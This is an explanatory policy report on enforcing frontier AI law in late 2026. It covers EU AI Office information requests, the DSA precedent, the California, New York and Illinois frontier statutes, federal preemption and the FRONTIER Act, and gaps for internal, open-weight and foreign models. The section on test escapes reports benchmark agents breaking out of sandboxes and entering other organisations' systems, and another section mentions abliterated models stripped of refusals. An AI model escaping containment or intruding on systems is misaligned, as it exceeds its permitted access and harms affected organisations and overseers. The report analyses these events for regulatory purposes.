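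Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months.

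Before enforcement began, Christoph had said the AI Office could start by routinely questioning every company, or by waiting for something to go wrong and reacting. The August requests had some of both. They went to far more companies than had been in trouble, which suggests a routine check, but they followed a summer in which AI agents from several developers had broken into other organisations' systems.

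The AI Office's October questions were more pointed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin was citing the Euronews report, which her outlet had not verified. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing. In her speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen did not name the two companies, but confirmed that the office had asked providers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

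In November the AI Office went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She also admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press.

She said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. She was not accusing them of hiding things. One reason she gave was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a worse problem than concealment for a law that relies on reporting, because fines can push a company to disclose what it knows but don't directly address what it has failed to notice. To find such failures, the AI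 Office would have to check how companies monitor their agents, which is one of the subjects it had asked about.

Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That is a broad reading, because Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and the Act's preamble allows the testing to be internal or external. The firmer requirement for outside evaluators is in the code. Companies that signed the code can hardly object, but Meta, which did not sign, could argue that it never accepted that obligation. If the Commission's reading prevails, the code will have set the standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

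In October, some reports said the EU was "investigating" Anthropic and OpenAI, but it had only requested information. Such a request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) points out. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026). This was still a plan, so four months into enforcement the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information.

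### Whether the office has enough people

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but most did not supervise advanced models. A Commission official told Soares that 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An earlier count in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* was almost the same.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising GPAI models alone by 2030. The office's 145 staff are not a comparable figure, because they include teams with other jobs. The compliance and safety teams have 72 people, less than half of what Pour Demain recommended, even if all of them worked only on GPAI models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which would bring the number to 110 if all of them went to this work, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

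Because the office has so few people, it matters which companies it examines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Sending requests to more than 30 companies doesn't fit that advice well, unless the office reads most of the answers quickly and spends most of its time on a handful. Its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it is doing something like this, though only after incidents drew its attention to those companies.

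The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of 2026, has added to the office's work and postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did not change the GPAI duties or the August 2026 start of enforcement, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in its WSGR Data Advisor. It also gave companies with AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content these systems generate.

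At the same time, the AI Office became responsible for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. This lets one regulator look at both the model and the product, but it gives a small office more to supervise. The Act also gained a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the ban. The Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on 2 December, the day the ban took effect, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

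### What the Digital Services Act suggests

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest guide to how the Commission may use its new powers, since it also makes large companies assess the risks they create and lets the Commission fine them directly. The largest platforms' duties under the DSA began in August 2023. That December, the Commission opened its first formal proceeding, against the social network X, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they mattered anyway, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw that the Commission would pursue them.

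The AI Office is not late compared with that record. It sent formal requests three weeks after it gained its powers, and if it opened a proceeding in December 2026, it would have taken four months, about as long as the DSA team took. But according to Christoph, the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases to draw on.

Enforcement of the DSA has since been slow. By December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined Temu €200 million, AliExpress €550 million and X €120 million. X's fine came two years after its case opened. At that pace, a fine under the AI Act would probably concern a model that its developer had long since replaced.

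Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better conduct, not fines for their own sake. This defence has some merit. The Commission had just closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content, which helps users more than a payment to the EU budget would. But the Commission is also under political pressure to be lenient. Soares reports that when it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the leading AI developers are also American, so enforcing the AI Act against them could provoke a similar reaction.

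The case most relevant to the AI Act concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings 32 months later, in December 2026. It found that the risk to users had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The AI Act also depends on risk reports written by companies, and the AI Office has fewer people to read them.

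## What do American laws require, and can Washington override the states?

The United States regulates frontier AI mainly through state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute aimed at the largest developers, and all three rely, like the EU, on documents that companies write about themselves. The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from making their own AI rules. A president can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, though it had not done so by early December 2026.

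### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 set the pattern by requiring each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it handles catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the text of the law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. For example, the company must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company.

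New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same list. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). By then, California legislators had changed SB 53 considerably at AI developers' request. Hochul objected that the New York legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

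All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time.

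A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California lets them choose another "reasonable schedule", while New York allows this only if its regulator agrees.

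Finally, developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a break-in like those by AI agents in the summer of 2026 is not necessarily a reportable incident.

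| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
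| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The New York entries follow the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois audit duty and penalties come from Latham & Watkins (2026), and the Illinois date for frameworks comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, a company that operates in all three states will probably find it simplest to meet the shortest deadline everywhere,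 so 72 hours may become national practice in 2027.

The penalties are small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million every hour, and the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Penalties do add up across violations, and a lawsuit from a state attorney general brings bad publicity. New York's original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

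The civil penalties for these breaches also apply only to large developers. A company that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. If it doesn't, the attorney general can't seek these penalties. The EU can block or recall a model because it is dangerous, but none of the three laws gives officials that power.

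### How the state laws stay current

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, so some of the rules they follow can change without a vote by legislators. A company that learns of a new danger in March can add a test for it in April.

The compute threshold is harder to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. The legislature must pass any change, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

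New York gave its regulator more power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as what companies disclose after an incident. It also charges large developers for its running costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* included a similar fee in a version from before final passage. California's law has none. A regulator that can bill the industry is harder to underfund, although it may still struggle to hire people who understand AI tests.

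People outside government will see little of the evidence that might show a law has gone out of date. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The first summaries are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The New York and Illinois summaries must also recommend any changes the law needs.

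The state laws already allow federal rules to stand in for their own. In California and New York, a regulator may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. The Illinois bill went further and let a qualifying federal rule replace the whole act if that rule also required independent audits. These provisions remove duplicate paperwork without Washington having to override the states.

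### A company can lower its own standard

The design's main weakness is that each company sets its own standard. The laws specify which subjects a framework must cover but not how safe a model has to be. A company could promise three rounds of outside testing before every release and later replace that with one in-house test. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

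The penalties may also encourage vague promises, because a state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. A company that promises never to release a model scoring above a given level on a test of hacking ability might break that promise within months. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend a promise to "test thoroughly", which the company will rarely break.

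These laws still have some value. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but they could ignore them without legal consequences. Now a large developer can be taken to court for breaking a specific promise that remains in its framework. If it weakens a promise, it must publicly explain why, which gives customers, journalists and legislators something to object to.

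Illinois adds an outside audit. Under a version of its bill that predates final passage, the auditor had to have technical experience with frontier models and receive access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

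But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework should pass. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. But when Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, surveyed the state frontier laws that autumn, only Illinois law included a yearly compliance audit.

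The federal government has also asked companies to use outside auditors, but only voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that abandons it faces no fine, but risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could matter to a firm with government contracts.

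### The attempts to override state law

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts state law by implication, for example when a company can't obey both. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law with binding rules, but only if Congress has given them the power to make those rules.

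Congress first considered the broadest option, a binding ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The White House then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme's funding. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency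 Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Butler is right about the order's legal effect. An executive order directs federal officials, so state laws remain in force after the president signs one. The task force can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state's law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Withholding money puts more immediate pressure on states, although they can challenge in court any funding conditions that Congress never authorised.

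Political pressure can work without a court ruling. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, resembled the three state laws. It used the same compute threshold and put the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children might use. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

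On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. It's unclear how much the letter contributed, though a Republican legislature had good reason to take it seriously.

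Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Unlike SB 53, the act dealt with AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a new law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration therefore got a weaker law without showing that the old one was invalid. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, but a lawsuit costs a state money and creates uncertainty even if the state would eventually win.

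On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, so it might help the administration's arguments in court but wouldn't bind a judge. The FTC also can't create a conflict between state and federal law just by announcing one. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

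Illinois enacted SB 315 five days after the FTC's vote. Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. Connecticut had also passed a broad AI law that year over a technology trade group's objections, but its rules for frontier developers are narrower and concern internal reporting and whistleblowers.

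### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In March 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework to Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House's first bipartisan draft of such a standard, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

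Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, meaning it would replace them with federal duties that state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Some on the right also objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

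Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws, but it classes a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover many well-funded laboratories that the state laws treat as small, but not a laboratory that spends billions before it has sold anything.

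The bill would also partly fix the main weakness in the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, not only whether it followed its own framework.

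The definition of "good enough" is debatable, however. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expects a model to speed up medical research enormously could therefore accept a considerable chance of disaster. Two honest assessors could also reach opposite conclusions, because nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

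The bill partly addresses the pacing problem. A verification organisation must explain how its methods will keep up with new models, and it loses its licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. But the Under Secretary can't lower the compute threshold, only raise it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress will have to amend the law to cover them.

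The bill's strongest federal power is the emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

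A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for one violation lasting 45 days. Ordinary breaches of the bill's reporting and audit duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, however long the violation lasts.

In return, the July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI, and decide what AI their agencies buy. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would stay in force.

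For someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk, this might be a good trade. The federal bill has higher penalties than the state laws, minimum standards for frameworks and a way to stop a dangerous model. But an administration hostile to regulation could write weak standards and never issue an emergency order, and states could no longer fill the gap. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties but not make them stricter.

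### One standard or many

The industry argues for federal preemption on the grounds that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, made this case at a debate in Washington on 1 December. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," and pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He added that different definitions of AI products create uncertainty, and that smaller businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

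These are real problems, but they are weaker arguments against the three frontier laws. A small business doesn't train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws are also very similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden (2026), still describes an "emerging patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model taking shape. Illinois's audit requirement is the first big departure from that model, but the second description still fits frontier safety better, at least until more states add their own requirements.

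CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count covers state AI bills in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the three frontier laws. Overriding only those three would surely save much less than $600 billion.

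The states' main reply is that three years is too long to wait. On 16 June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that the technology industry would "weaponize" it in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said in the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". METR's measure supports his point. If time horizons double every four months, they would double nine times in three years. A state that discovered a new danger in the first year would have to wait for Congress to act or for the freeze to end.

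A freeze with an end date at least gives states their powers back if Congress does nothing. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no end date for its ban, so it could last longer than three years, though it covers fewer subjects. Fiefia accepts that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, most of which the July bill would have left to them.

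The states allow less variation in rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on catastrophic AI risk adopted since January 2025, and the Illinois law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Legislators in both states evidently agree with the industry that having too many rulebooks is a problem, but disagree with it about which government should write the single one.

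### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which changed the prospects for preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

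On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the ban on new state obligations with "floor" preemption. Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

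Floor preemption removes most of the states' objection, but the industry loses much of what it wanted, because a company would still have to track every state with stricter rules. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are more protective, and this isn't always obvious. For example, a state could set a stricter deadline than the federal law for reporting incidents, such as 24 hours, but impose a smaller fine. Trahan had not published the bill's full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether it would compare laws as a whole or clause by clause, or who would settle disputes.

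Butler told the December debate that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law and leave direct conflicts to ordinary preemption. If the federal standard were high enough, few states would have much reason to exceed it, and companies would get something close to a single rulebook.

The elections make a sweeping ban on state laws unlikely in the next two years, but they don't guarantee a federal law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the FRONTIER Act passes in the last weeks of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto a bill that left strict state laws in place. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

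None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027 with its July timetable, large developers would not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors under it until January 2028, the same month as in Illinois.

State legislatures may well move first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House letter. He plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027.

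## Which AI models and uses fall between the rules?

The EU's rules apply only once a company places its model on the European market. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only once a company trains a model above the compute threshold, and their heaviest duties also depend on the company's revenue. A dangerous model can therefore legally escape regulation if its developer does not release it, trains it with less compute than the threshold, or keeps it out of the strictest markets. Rules that do apply may still be impossible to enforce if the developer is abroad or has given the model away.

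### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their models before they sell them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Developers also use their best models to help build the next ones, which worries safety researchers because few outsiders can see what those models are doing.

Article 2 of the AI Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act applies to a company that places either on the EU market. It also applies to a company that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Article 2 has no such wording for models, although the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to models.

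Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 3, this covers any supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. A free chatbot clearly qualifies, but a company that lets its own engineers use a model may not be supplying it to the market.

Other provisions suggest that it doesn't. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

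Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, nevertheless thinks the Act covers most internal use. His better argument is that engineers usually use a model through a coding agent or some other tool built on it, and a company that supplies such a tool to its staff in Europe has put a system into service. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, would then treat the model inside the tool as placed on the market. Pistillo would still exempt testing before such use, and systems that exist solely for scientific research.

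But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would struggle to argue that a model writing the code for its next product is inessential, but no court has settled the point.

A company may find it easier to avoid the Act by using a model only outside the EU. If only its San Francisco staff use the model, the company is not obviously using it "in the Union". But the Act also covers foreign systems if someone in the EU uses their output, so Pistillo argues that sending the model's research results to European colleagues could bring the system within the law. The company could avoid this by not sending the results.

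Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run. The code of practice requires signatories to manage systemic risk throughout that life, so the duties cover the development of a model that later goes on sale. It is harder to decide whether they cover a model that its developer never intends to sell.

California's SB 53 avoids this puzzle by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. But the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the state may never receive a report when a model used internally breaks into another company's systems.

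### When a test escapes

The gap became a practical problem in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws, when an agent found an unknown flaw in its test environment and reached the internet. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the agent then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, using weak passwords or services that required no login.

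ECO describes more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that their developers never release.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two answers given to Euronews on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. An anonymous Commission official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say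 that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording. The Act applies to models based on their supply, not their effects in Europe, and failing to contain an agent is hard to describe as supplying it. The virus comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but not which article grants it.

Scannell's objection assumes that the company had only tested the model. If OpenAI's European staff had been using the model in their daily work, then on Pistillo's reading it was already on the market and the exemption no longer covered it. The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That argument seems weaker, because the phrase suggests a trial that the developer planned.

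Even under the official's theory, the Commission would have to show an effect in Europe. Euronews reported that the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, while Hardwareluxx reported that it did not affect other customer-facing models and datasets. The answers to the Commission's November questions could decide whether the theory fits the facts. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission also asked which models had caused the incidents and what the companies had changed since.

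The Commission has meanwhile been asking companies about the phase in which it says it won't enforce. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first information requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Companies may well answer such questions even if they doubt the Commission's legal power to ask them. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

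Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Disclosure could then depend on companies' goodwill, which may not be enough. The scientific panel's experts have also expressed concern that many incidents go unreported.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act also applies to providers wherever they are based, so on paper, a Chinese provider of a powerful open model has the same duties as a Californian provider of a closed one.

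Publishing a model's weights nevertheless makes it much harder to enforce those duties that depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. Once people have copied the weights to their own machines, the developer can do none of this with those copies, and an order to withdraw the model removes only the official download. The AI Office can still demand a risk report or a summary of the training data, because these depend only on what the developer knows.

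Users can also remove the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Many are available on Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, says this lets a model answer questions it would previously have refused but does not make it more capable.

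Someone who strips the safeguards from a model will usually escape the GPAI rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less. The sites that host modified models would be a natural place to intervene, but the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) finds that the Act barely addresses them.

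The Act may also apply to people it was not written for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers could be liable. A doctoral student who shares a small model might therefore have duties that a large company avoids by not releasing a powerful one.

Penalties can also be hard to collect from foreign developers. The Act requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which gives the AI Office a point of contact. But a company with no European assets or customers has little reason to pay a fine.

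Italy ran into this problem under privacy law in January 2025, when its data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anybody in Italy could still download the model's weights. The AI Office would face the same difficulty with a developer that refused to cooperate.

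How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI, put the gap between leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. METR's time horizon has recently been doubling in about that time. If Mozilla is right, a safeguard that only closed developers apply will often keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available for a few months. That delay is still useful, because a software company could use a closed model to find and repair its security flaws before attackers get an open model that is equally good at finding them. But the estimate is for overall capability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread more quickly or more slowly.

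### Staying below a threshold

The EU's compute threshold already misses capable models such as DeepSeek's V3. CERRE expects it to become a poor proxy for risk as developers rely more on distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers), fine-tuning and small specialised models. V3's low training compute doesn't show that DeepSeek was trying to avoid European law, because compute is expensive and American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

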